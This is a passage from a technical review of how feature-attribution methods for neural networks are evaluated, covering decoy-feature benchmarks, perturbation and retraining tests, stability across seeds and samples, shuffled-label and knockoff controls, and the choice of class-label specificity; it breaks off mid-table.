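The classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Passemiers and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to it, among them plain gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and estimated Shapley values. For comparison they used a random forest, which averages 500 decision trees and ranks features by how well splits on them separate the classes, and TreeSHAP applied to the same forest. They also tried LassoNet, a network trained to drop features it doesn't need, and mRMR, which needs no classifier and looks for features that share information with the label but not with each other. These are the average best-$p$ scores in percent:

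| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attribution methods on the network | 24–27 | 52–55 | 33–36 | 55–56 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 |
| mRMR | 100 | 13 | 82 | 75 |
| Random forest | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |
| TreeSHAP on the forest | 100 | 40 | 82 | 78 |
| Chance level | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

The ten attribution methods hardly differ. On RING, each found 31 to 35 of 132 possible hits (2 features × 6 folds × 11 sizes), compared with 24 expected from a random ranking.

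The trees do badly on XOR because they grow one feature at a time, each time taking the split that best separates the classes. In RING, a single feature already helps. No example with $x_1$ below 0.03 is positive, but about 80% are positive when $x_1$ is near 0.27. In XOR, half of the examples are positive whatever the value of $x_1$, so a split on $x_1$ alone gains nothing and a decoy that happens to separate the training examples slightly scores higher. Three splits would represent XOR perfectly, but the first gives no benefit on its own. mRMR fails for the same reason, because it scores the relevance of each feature separately. TreeSHAP's 40% is therefore largely due to the forest, though perhaps not entirely, since the forest's own ranking reached 55%.

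### Most of the networks had not learned the ring

On RING, the AUROC of every model except the random forest approached 0.5 at the six of 11 sizes with more than 32 features. A network that classifies new examples no better than chance has not learned the ring, so an attribution that ranks decoys first may describe the network correctly. At the smallest size every ranking is perfect, so only the four sizes from 4 to 32 features provide much evidence about attribution.

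The XOR averages fit the same explanation. A method that found both relevant features at every size up to 64 features and neither beyond that would average 6/11, or 54.5%, which is the highest score among the ten methods. LassoNet averaged 82%, or 9/11. It ranked both relevant features first at sizes up to 512, and its AUROC stayed above 0.9 over the same range. The averages are close to the share of sizes at which the network had learned the rule.

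The data did contain enough information. With 2,048 features there are about 2.1 million pairs, and only one of them predicts all 1,000 XOR labels, so an exhaustive search would find it. The networks instead fitted the training examples in an easier way. *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, trained the network on decoys alone and switched off early stopping, which normally ends training when results on held-out examples stop improving. With 64 decoys, the network could fit all 1,000 labels by memorising them. With $m$ features it has $16m + 305$ weights, or 1,329 with 64 features and about 33,000 with 2,048. After a 12-hour automated search for better training settings, AUROCs were still only 0.57 on RING and 0.58 on XOR.

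The journal version also used a much weaker penalty on large weights. The ten attribution methods now averaged 30% to 34% on RING and 55% to 58% on XOR. The weaker penalty may not be the only reason the scores changed, but on RING they changed more between versions than they differ between methods.

Passemiers and colleagues conclude that attribution methods for networks are still far from reliable at finding a few interacting features among many irrelevant ones. This is fair advice for someone who wants to find relevant features with 1,000 examples, because both the training and the attribution must succeed. But they acknowledge that a ranking depends on how well the model suits the data, so their result doesn't show that the attribution methods themselves are unreliable.

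They also ranked the features of 11 real datasets and trained a random forest on the top ones. On most datasets nearly all methods scored about the same, although TreeSHAP did much worse than the others on COIL-20, HAR and DOROTHEA. The network's attributions did clearly worse on MADELON, which has 20 relevant features, scoring 0.61 to 0.65 on a combination of AUROC and AUPRC, against 0.97 for the forest's own ranking. The comparison slightly favours the forest's ranking, because a random forest was also used to evaluate the rankings.

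### A causal graph and repeated training

The fifth synthetic dataset comes from a graph of variables that influence one another. Seven features cause the label and others only correlate with it through a shared cause, making 81 predictive features in total. In the first version of the study, each of the ten attribution methods placed about one of the seven causes in its top seven (14% to 19%), and TreeSHAP placed two (29%). Input times gradient and occlusion seemed slightly better, but this advantage disappeared in the journal version. We shouldn't expect attributions to single out the causes here, because a network that only has to predict the label can use a correlated feature just as well.

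Passemiers and colleagues also compared rankings computed from held-out examples, from training examples, and by bootstrapping. For bootstrapping, they retrained the network ten times on random samples of the training data and averaged the attributions. They report that bootstrapping affected the quality of the ranking, but they left it out of the main benchmark because of the computing time.

Averaging attributions across networks can help only if the networks have learned at least a weak signal; otherwise, it just produces a steadier ranking of noise. Suppose a relevant feature's attribution is typically one standard deviation above the average decoy's. In a single network, about 325 of 2,046 decoys would rank higher by chance. Averaging ten networks with independent errors would increase the advantage to 3.2 standard deviations, and only one or two decoys would rank higher. Networks trained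 on overlapping samples share some of their errors, so the real gain is smaller.

### Separating the network's learning from the attribution

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses the term "blame problem" for this uncertainty about whether the model or the explanation is at fault, and finds it in nearly every kind of evaluation. There are two ways to reduce the problem in a decoy-feature test.

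**Evaluators should score only models that generalize.** Decoys carry no information about the labels of new examples, so a high AUROC on new examples must come from the relevant features. The evaluator can set a minimum AUROC, such as 0.95, before computing any attributions, and report how many models failed to reach it. The outputs of a model that passes may still depend on some decoys because the model memorized training examples. The evaluator can check this by shuffling all the decoys among the test examples. If the outputs change, some attribution to decoys is correct.

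This approach leaves out the hardest cases, which are often the ones users care about. It is also weaker when features are correlated, because methods with similar predictive accuracy often select different features, as *Interpretable deep neural network identifies robust biomarkers for diseases* reports for biological data.

**Fix the network.** The evaluator can set the weights by hand, as in AttributionLab, which *XAI-Units* (2025) treats as a condition for trusting a ground truth derived from synthetic data. For XOR such a network is easy to write down. Rescale each feature to $u_j = 2x_j - 1$, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and let

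$$f(u) = |u_1 - u_2| - |u_1 + u_2| .$$

The output is positive exactly when $u_1$ and $u_2$ have opposite signs. Four hidden neurons are enough to compute it, and every decoy has a weight of zero. For the input $u_1 = 0.8$, $u_2 = -0.3$, the output is 0.6, and the attributions with a zero reference are:

| Method | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Each decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
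| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The gradient credits whichever of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is closer to zero, which is each of them in half of all examples. Averaged over many examples, all four methods rank both relevant features first and score 100%, regardless of the number of decoys. These methods can therefore ignore an unused feature, so their low scores on RING must have another cause. The fixed network is a harder test for LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate attributions from random samples and can mistakenly credit an unused feature. To make the test harder for the other methods too, the evaluator can give each decoy a small known weight.

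The four methods in the table have the same best-$p$ score but disagree about this input, so the score misses differences between their explanations of individual inputs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also criticises existing tests on tabular data for using a single ground truth for a whole dataset, which is unsuited to methods that explain individual predictions.

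Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the ground truth from a transparent model. In logistic regression, for example, each feature's term $w_j x_j$ in the log-odds can serve as its correct attribution. But a method that succeeds on logistic regression may still fail on a neural network.

### Plain gradients in ChaosMining

*ChaosMining* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion about networks. Its main tests use 15 formulas, each with 1 to 10 relevant features mixed with 100 irrelevant ones. A network with three layers of 100 neurons learns to predict the formula's value from 8,000 training examples. The score is again the share of the top $k$ features that are relevant, where $k$ is the number of relevant features, so the chance level is between 1% and 9%.

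Plain gradients found the relevant features more often than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion did, and *ChaosMining* concludes that plain gradients suffice for selecting features. When the task was to match the correct numerical attributions, which follow from the formulas, integrated gradients came closest, occlusion was second and plain gradients were last. The order probably changed because integrated gradients give little credit to a relevant feature whose value is close to the reference of zero. This is right for measuring the feature's contribution but lowers its rank for that example.

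When the researchers changed one benchmark setting at a time, attribution quality mostly rose and fell with how well the network generalized. More training data, fewer irrelevant features and less noise in the target values improved both attributions and predictions. Wider networks did worse, possibly because they had more capacity to memorise irrelevant features. These are correlations across settings, but one would expect them, because the fixed XOR network shows that features are easy to rank once a network doesn't use the decoys.

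In a test with images, the researchers pasted a small photograph into a background about 50 times its size. Plain gradients usually located it best, although occlusion was better when the photograph was always in the centre of a picture of flowers. They also planned a test with sound recordings in which the position of the relevant part varied, but dropped it because they scored only models that generalize and none of the models learned the task.

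### A separate ground truth for every example

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) scores attributions for individual predictions. The benchmark has 5,000 examples with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a formula, and the label is the class whose formula gives the highest value after noise is added. Five or six features appear in the formulas. The ground truth for each feature in an example comes from multiplying the formula's slope at that point by the feature's distance from its average. Katakam scored only examples that the network classified correctly, because a wrong prediction may rest on other features.

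One of the scores is the share of the absolute attribution that falls on noise features, where lower is better:

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Input times gradient | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Even spread over all features | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

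The networks were 92%, 85% and 84% accurate on new examples, so they had learned the tasks. But the established methods gave about half of their attribution to noise features when the classes depended on interactions, and LIME spread its attribution close to evenly across the features.

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, combines the gradients $g_i$ of all training examples into a matrix, $M = \frac1n \sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}$, and finds the directions in which these gradients are largest. It drops directions with less than 1% of the strength of the strongest one and filters the gradient of the example being explained through the rest. It then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average.

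This brings the attribution closer to the formulas, but not necessarily to what the network computes. The networks fitted every training label, including those that the added noise had made wrong, so they must have memorised some of the labels, perhaps using noise features. Leaving out misclassified test examples does not undo this memorisation. If a network does react to a noise feature in a particular example, the filter hides this. The filter could also be a problem when one class is rare. If a feature matters only for a class with less than 1% of the training examples, and the gradients of both classes are equally large, the filter removes the feature entirely.

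The ground truth also has a weakness, because predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the three class scores. A network can add the same function to all three without changing any prediction, so training data cannot force it to learn Katakam's formulas. Even an exact attribution for a network with perfect predictions could therefore match the ground truth poorly. Explaining the difference between two class scores would avoid this.

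### Planted variants among half a million

The largest of these tests uses real genetic data. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than 500,000 genetic variants in about 300,000 people. They planted 400 artificial variants related to height in four ways. An additive variant has an effect with each copy, a dominant one needs a single copy and a recessive one needs two. The remaining 100 form pairs that are informative only in combination, much as in XOR. This is the share of planted variants that reached the top 1% of the ranking:

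| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy inputs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Linear test of each variant | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chance level | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The reference input set every variant to its most common form. Most people have the common form of a rare variant, so integrated gradients must give that variant a score of zero for them, which lowers its average. This probably explains the poor result for dominant variants, since only 10% to 14% of people carried one. Adding noise to the input moves everyone's data away from the reference, and the variants return to the top of the ranking.

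All the attribution methods missed about 80% of the paired variants. Reynolds and Pan do not report whether the network had learned these pairs, so we again cannot tell whether the network or the attribution methods caused the misses. They could check by shuffling one planted pair among the test participants and recording whether the predicted heights change.

For real variants, where nobody knows the full ground truth, Reynolds and Pan trained another network with one decoy for each variant. They made the decoys by reassigning real genotypes to other participants, which keeps the frequency of each variant but breaks its link with height. If useless real variants reach the top of the ranking as often as decoys do, the share of useful ones among the real variants there is

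$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys at the top}}{\text{real variants at the top}},$$

with a chance level of 0. In the top 1%, precision was 0.92 for plain gradients and 0.77 for integrated gradients, which corresponds to about 900 and 2,200 decoys among 11,703 features. The estimate counts a variant as useful if it merely sits near a causal one and is inherited with it, so a high value does not mean that the attribution has found the causes.

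### Signal, sample size and scoring

| Benchmark | Examples | Features | Target | What the score assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passemiers and colleagues, RING and XOR | 1,000 | 2 to 2,048 | Two classes | One ranking per trained model |
| *ChaosMining*, formulas | 10,000 | 101 to 110 | A number | Top features and numerical values |
| Katakam | 5,000 | 20 | Three classes | Correctly classified examples |
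| Reynolds and Pan | About 300,000 | Over 500,000 | A number | One ranking per trained model |

The different results for additive features are explained by how far each feature's effect stands out from chance, not by the ratio of examples to features. That ratio was about 0.5 both in the largest test of Passemiers and colleagues and in that of Reynolds and Pan, yet Reynolds and Pan's genetic networks found every additive variant. With $n$ training examples, a feature whose correlation with the target is $\rho$ stands out by about $\rho\sqrt{n}$ standard errors. The planted variants had correlations between 0.018 and 0.070, which gives 9 to 35 standard errors with 250,000 people, while the strongest of 500,000 unrelated variants would reach about 5. Passemiers and colleagues had roughly 670 examples left for training. With that many, a correlation of 0.070 gives 1.8 standard errors, and about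 140 of 2,046 decoys would look stronger.

RING and XOR have rules that predict every label perfectly. They are difficult instead because neither feature correlates linearly with the label on its own, so the network has little signal to learn from at the start of training. *ChaosMining* provides more signal, with about 80 training examples per feature and a numerical target, which carries more information than a binary label.

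An evaluator with 300 patients and 20,000 genes should therefore not rely on a benchmark with 10,000 examples. In such a study, a gene needs a correlation of about 0.23 with the disease just to match the strongest of 20,000 unrelated genes. The evaluator can learn more by planting features of known strength in the study's own data, including some that matter only in pairs, and checking on held-out patients that the classifier uses them before scoring any attribution.

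## Removing features and repeating the training when labels are few

There is usually no ground truth for the attributions of real genes or pixels. An evaluator can still remove features and see how the output changes, or retrain the classifier and compare the attributions. Both checks are harder with thousands of features and only a few hundred labelled examples.

### Perturbation tests with thousands of features

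A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels. Suppose 1,000 of them show the object and together raise the output by 0.8, each by the same amount. Covering one of these pixels then lowers the output by 0.0008, and side effects of covering it, such as a new edge in the picture, could easily change the output by more. Removing thousands of pixels at once measurably changes the output, but the image looks less like a training image as more pixels are removed. Gevaert and colleagues stop their deletion test at 15% of the pixels for this reason.

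Correlated features cause another problem because they can replace each other. If ten genes rise and fall together and a network responds to the highest of them, removing any one gene changes almost nothing, even though the group may determine the prediction. An attribution that correctly ranks these genes first gets no credit until the test has removed nearly all of them.

Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, trained networks to predict cancer patients' survival from the activity of 2,000 genes. One of their six attribution methods shuffles a single gene's values among patients and measures the loss in accuracy. When they applied it to different networks for the same cancer, the top-ranked genes overlapped hardly more than expected by chance. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic patient data created when shuffling breaks the links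 between genes that work together. But shuffling one gene in 2,000 may also have had too little effect to measure. Their accuracy score counts the pairs of patients that a network puts in the right order, and with 287 to 918 patients per cancer, the order may have changed in few pairs.

### Sensitivity-n and the removal of whole regions

In a Sensitivity-n test, the attributions of the removed features would ideally add up to the change in output for every set $S$ of $n$ features. No method achieves this in general for every $n$, so the score is a correlation across random sets:

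$$\text{Sens}_n = \operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S)\Big).$$

The small classifier $f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5\,x_1x_2 + 0.3\,x_3$ has so few features that one can check every set. At $(1,1,1,1)$, with zero as the replacement value, the correlations are:

| Features removed | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
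| 3 | 0.49 | −0.07 |

Occlusion is perfect for $n=1$ because it measures exactly the change in output when one feature is removed. Shapley values do better for larger sets. An evaluator who tries several values of $n$ and reports only one can therefore choose which method appears better.

With many features, random sets also become too similar. A random set of 5,000 pixels from the photograph above contains about 100 of the 1,000 object pixels, give or take 9. Removing it lowers the output by about 0.08, and this drop varies between sets by only 0.008. If side effects of masking change the output by about 0.05, even a perfect attribution gets a correlation of only 0.15. Estimating this correlation from 100 sets, as Gevaert and colleagues do, adds a standard error of about 0.10.

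Suppose we now divide the picture into 100 regions of 500 pixels, two of which make up the object, and remove ten regions at random. Most sets of ten contain no object region, but some do, so the drop varies by 0.17. If the side effects stay the same, the correlation rises to about 0.96 and its standard error falls to about 0.01.

Gevaert and colleagues call the regional version Seg-Sensitivity-n. They repeated both versions 100 times on 256 images from each of eight datasets and divided the squared mean by the variance to get a signal-to-noise ratio. The regional version had the higher ratio throughout. The gain was largest on ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, whose images are 224 by 224 pixels, and smaller on the five datasets whose images are 28 by 28 or 32 by 32. Because a measure could reach a high ratio by giving every image nearly the same score, they also checked how much of the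 total variance came from repeating the measurement. That share was much lower for the regional version, especially with large images.

Removing pixels in groups makes the evaluation coarser, so an attribution that finds the right region but the wrong pixels inside it scores as well as a precise one. Gene data have no neighbouring pixels to group, so the evaluator has to group genes by correlations or known pathways, and the result depends on that choice.

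The study also compared 14 attribution methods on these datasets. Scores on different measures were mostly weakly correlated, so a method that does well on one may do poorly on another. Changing the replacement value within one measure usually mattered less. On ImageNet, scores with a constant colour and with random noise correlated at 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion.

On the smallest images, most methods beat random attributions on nearly every measure. On the largest, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some measures, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and expected gradients did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps and the other three produce fine-grained ones. Rankings also differed between datasets. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but lost to it on most images of handwritten digits.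 Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot study on the evaluator's own data (they used 64 images) and dropping any measure whose ranking of the methods varies greatly between images.

### Sampled replacements and retraining

Koenen and Wright mention two alternatives to replacing a removed feature with a fixed value: drawing values that fit the remaining features, and retraining the model without the removed feature.

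Replacing removed features with realistic values keeps the input close to the training data. It requires several draws for each removal and a model of how the features vary together, which the evaluator can fit to unlabelled examples. However, the drawn values can restore the information that the test was supposed to remove. Suppose $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both equal 2, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Drawing $x_1$ given $x_2$ yields 1.8 on average, so the output falls by only 0.2, even though the classifier uses only $x_1$.

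Remove-and-retrain masks the top-ranked features in every example, trains a new classifier on the masked data and measures the loss in accuracy. Retraining makes masked inputs familiar to the classifier. Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used the procedure with brain scans in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because the new classifier can use features that the original one ignored, and because the shape of the masked area can reveal the class.

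Suppose two genes are copies of each other and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the second gene no credit. When the test removes the first gene and repeats the training, the new network uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution scores poorly. An attribution that wrongly credits both genes gets a better score, because the test removes both.

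Remove-and-retrain also needs held-out labels to measure accuracy, while an ordinary perturbation test doesn't need them. With 100 held-out examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 examples in total.

Retraining on selected features can mislead when samples are very few. Victor (2026) gives an extreme example in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, where networks had to recognise heat stress in 13 coral samples from 90,579 molecular measurements. Training on all the measurements gave an average AUROC of 0.869. Continuing the training with only the 1,300 measurements that had the largest gradients gave 0.927, but using 1,300 chosen at random gave 0.936, so the improvement is not evidence that the gradients found the most useful measurements. Any test that retrains on selected features needs a comparison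 with randomly chosen ones.

| Remedy | Extra labels | Extra computing | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove groups | None | None, and often fewer runs | No distinction within a group |
| Draw replacements | None, but many unlabelled examples | A model of the features, and several runs per removal | Correlated features restore the removed information |
| Remove and retrain | Held-out labels for every comparison | One training run per method, share removed and seed | The new classifier may use other features |

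Testing six attribution methods at five shares of removed features, with ten seeds each, already requires 300 training runs, plus 50 for random removal. Reynolds and Pan consider this prohibitive for a whole genome.

### Randomness of the method, the seed and the labelled sample

Attributions for the same example can differ because the method samples at random, because training started from another seed, or because the network learned from other labelled examples. An evaluator can measure the three separately:

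1. **Method.** Keep the network and the example fixed, repeat the explanation about 20 times, and compute the variance of each feature's attribution. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, use this estimate. It is zero for deterministic methods such as plain gradients.
2. **Seed.** Keep the labelled training examples fixed and retrain with different seeds. Explain the same examples with the same reference data each time.
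3. **Labelled sample.** Draw new training samples with replacement from the labelled data, separately within each class so that the rare class keeps its size. Train with several seeds on each. The explained set needs no labels, so unlabelled examples can serve and leave more labelled ones for training.

The following invented numbers are one gene's attributions, in hundredths, from 12 networks:

| Training sample | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Variance |
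|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 15 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The variance within a sample averages 4.5. If repeated explanations of one network have a variance of 0.5, the seed accounts for the other 4.0. The four means have a variance of 18, but 4.5/3 = 1.5 of this arises because each mean covers only three networks, which leaves 16.5 for the labelled sample. The total variance is 21, and 79% of it comes from the choice of labelled examples. Averaging ten networks trained on one sample would reduce the variance only to about 17, and reducing it much further would require more patients.

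These estimates are rough when labels are few. Each network trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Stopping rules can also distort the comparison. Victor withdrew the conclusions of three earlier versions of the coral study after finding that a single validation example had determined which stage of training was evaluated. The standard network had seemed to perform at chance because its score came from the first training step. The corrected version trains every network for the same 50 steps.

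Changing only the random seed can change a heatmap a great deal. *Signal or noise?* compares heatmaps from networks trained on the same electrocardiograms with different starting weights. The average correlation between heatmaps was 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM, and 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

*The Attribution Impossibility* reports that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models that differed only in their seed. This rose to 37% when each model also had its own train-test split. The paper attributes the increase to the change in which examples were explained, but the labelled examples used for training also changed, which probably accounts for part of it.

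### Stability in genomic and brain-imaging studies

Zuo and colleagues trained 50 networks for each of 15 cancers by repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times. They compared the top 100 genes from different networks with the Kuncheva index, which corrects for chance:

$$K = \frac{r\,d - k^2}{k\,(d-k)} .$$

Here $r$ is the number of genes that two lists share, $k = 100$ is the length of each list, and $d = 2{,}000$ is the total number of genes. Two random lists share five genes on average, which gives an index of 0. For lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, DeepSHAP had a median index above 0.41, so two lists typically shared about 44 genes. Shuffling one gene at a time had a median index of about 0.02 across all cancers, or roughly seven shared genes.

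Even in the better result, more than half of the list depended on the seed and the sample, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The training sets also overlapped, so networks trained on entirely new patients would probably agree less. Zuo and colleagues suggest using stability as a sign of biological validity, since more stable lists contained more genes that individually predict survival. But a gene with a strong individual effect is easier to find in every sample, and their count leaves out genes that matter only in combination. Many of the networks had also learned little, with a median accuracy score of 0.622, where guessing gives 0.5.

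Smaller studies found similar problems. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, trained networks on 60 lung-cell samples, half of them infected with influenza. Changing only the starting weights and which neurons were randomly switched off during training could move a molecule from the top 1% of the SHAP ranking towards the middle. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, split 72 leukaemia patients into training and test sets in three different ways. Each split gave a different list of top genes, although the model classified every test patient correctly each time.

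Xiang and colleagues also simulated 600 examples with 1,000 features, ten of them relevant. A SHAP ranking from a single model gave the strongest relevant feature an attribution of zero. When they combined the attributions from ten refitted models, eight of the ten relevant features were in the top 12, the same number as with 1,000 refits. Ten refits may therefore be enough to find most of the relevant features, but one ranked only 317th. With 1,000 refits, none ranked below 85th. These models were boosted decision trees, which give a feature an attribution of exactly zero if no tree uses it, so a single neural network might not miss a feature as completely.

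In brain imaging, even large samples may be too small to identify predictive features reliably. *From maps to models* measures how reliable the features of predictive models are across training samples. With 1,000 participants, no measure reached an intraclass correlation of 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. With 10,000, 72% did, but none exceeded 0.75. Yet few researchers check the reliability of their attributions. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* reviewed 59 studies that predicted subtypes from several kinds of molecular data. Of the 22 that computed attributions or similar scores, it found only one that tested their stability or faithfulness.

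### Stability across inputs with similar outputs

Stability tests that alter the input have a different weakness when labels are few, because a poorly trained network may respond erratically to small changes, and a faithful attribution will then change too. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to copies of one image, and a network misclassified about half of them.

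They propose to compare an input $x$ only with inputs $\tilde{x}$ that the network treats similarly. If $F_y$ is the network's raw score for the predicted class, the conditions and the resulting measure are

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho, \qquad \text{OSR}(x) = \mathrm{E}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2 ,$$

where a lower value means a more stable attribution. To find suitable inputs, they train an image generator on about 1,500 copies of each image. This needs no labels and takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

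Kiourti and colleagues tested the new measure on three image datasets, each with a well-trained and a badly trained network. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older stability measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. On chest X-rays, the older measure ranked guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, third for one network and last for the other. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

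A constant order is consistent with the measure assessing only the method, but doesn't prove it. The formula compares attributions without rescaling them, so a method that produces small numbers could look stable in any network. Gevaert and colleagues avoid this in their own stability test by scaling all attributions to the same overall size. The outputs also need not be very similar. The examples use $\delta = 5$, and a drop of 5 in one class's score can lower its probability from 0.999 to 0.87 if the other scores stay the same. A faithful attribution might well change over that range.

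The measure also doesn't replace a test of faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but scored lowest on a version of Sensitivity-n, while integrated gradients were less stable but more faithful. All the tests used images, so the measure's value for gene data is unknown.

### Shuffled labels

A stable ranking can still consist of false discoveries, for example if a method always favours features with large values. A shuffled-label control shows what the whole analysis produces when there is nothing to find. The evaluator reassigns the labels at random among the examples, repeats every step from feature selection to attribution, and does this perhaps 100 times. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

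$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

Victor ran this test on the coral networks' AUROC and found $p = 0.020$, so one of 100 shuffled runs matched the real result. This is evidence that the networks had learned something about heat stress, even though the choice of features made no measurable difference.

For attributions, the evaluator can record the largest average attribution of any feature in each shuffled run. If a feature's average attribution under the real labels exceeds 95% of these maxima, it is unlikely to be that large by chance, however many features there are. It is best to divide each attribution by the total first, because a network that memorises shuffled labels can produce large attributions. In very small studies, the number of possible label assignments limits how low the p-value can go. With three patients in each of two groups, there are only 20 assignments, so the p-value cannot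 fall below 0.05.

Shuffling removes the link between the label and every feature at once, so it does not guard against crediting a harmless gene that is correlated with a relevant one.

### Knockoff features

Knockoffs are artificial features that address this problem. Each real feature gets a knockoff with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the label. More exactly, swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all of them unchanged, and the knockoffs must be independent of the label once the real features are known. The evaluator trains the network on both kinds of feature together and computes, for each feature $j$ and its knockoff $\tilde{j}$,

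$$W_j = \text{mean}\,|\phi_j| - \text{mean}\,|\phi_{\tilde{j}}| .$$

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond the others, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Strongly negative values therefore indicate how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the evaluator selects all features with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

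$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

With 30 features above the threshold $t$ and two below $-t$, the left side is 3/30, or 10%. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, but fewer relevant features will then pass the threshold.

Reynolds and Pan use simpler decoys, made by reassigning genotypes to other participants. This breaks the decoys' correlation with the real variants, so a harmless variant next to a causal one can easily outscore its decoy. A knockoff would keep that correlation, making the comparison fair. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge this advantage but consider the computing demands of knockoffs a problem at large scale.

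Knockoffs require no extra labels, but constructing them requires a good estimate of how all the features vary together, which data from unlabelled patients can improve. With 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, the estimate would be poor and the guarantee would be weaker. The network also has twice as many inputs.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must select at least ten features to meet a limit of 10%, so it may well select none if only four genes matter. A suppressor variable counts as a true discovery here, since it adds information once the other features are known. Someone looking for genes that are themselves associated with a disease would still have to test each selected gene separately.

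## Choosing how specific the class labels should be

Whoever prepares the training data has to decide whether to label a photograph of a great horned owl "great horned owl" or something broader, such as "bird". The choice affects which features the classifier learns to use and therefore what a faithful heatmap shows.

Suppose a classifier detects feathers ($F$) and ear tufts ($T$), which both equal 1 in the photograph, and computes three scores:

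$$y_{\text{great horned owl}} = 2F + T, \qquad y_{\text{barn owl}} = 2F - T, \qquad y_{\text{fox}} = -2F .$$

It turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way, by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The probability of "bird" is the sum of the two owls' probabilities, so the score for "bird" is $\log(e^{y_{\text{great horned owl}}} + e^{y_{\text{barn owl}}})$. Gradient times input gives different attributions for different questions:

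| Question | Feathers | Ear tufts |
|---|---|---|
| Why the score for "great horned owl"? | 2 | 1 |
| Why "great horned owl" and not "barn owl"? | 0 | 2 |
| Why "bird" and not "fox"? | 4 | 0.76 |

All three rows describe the same classifier and photograph. The tufts get some credit for "bird" because this classifier learned to use them to recognise one kind of bird. A classifier trained only on "bird" and "fox" would not need the tufts to tell the two classes apart.

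A perturbation test has to match the question too. Covering the tufts lowers the probability of "great horned owl" from 0.88 to 0.50 but leaves "bird" at 0.99. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about dogs. Fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat", and most existing tests consider only the score of a single class.

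### Moving up a label tree

Merging categories is easiest to define on a tree in which every category hangs below a broader one. The operation $c_k$ replaces a label with the category $k$ steps closer to the root. For the great horned owl, the steps are:

| $k$ | Level | Label |
|---|---|---|
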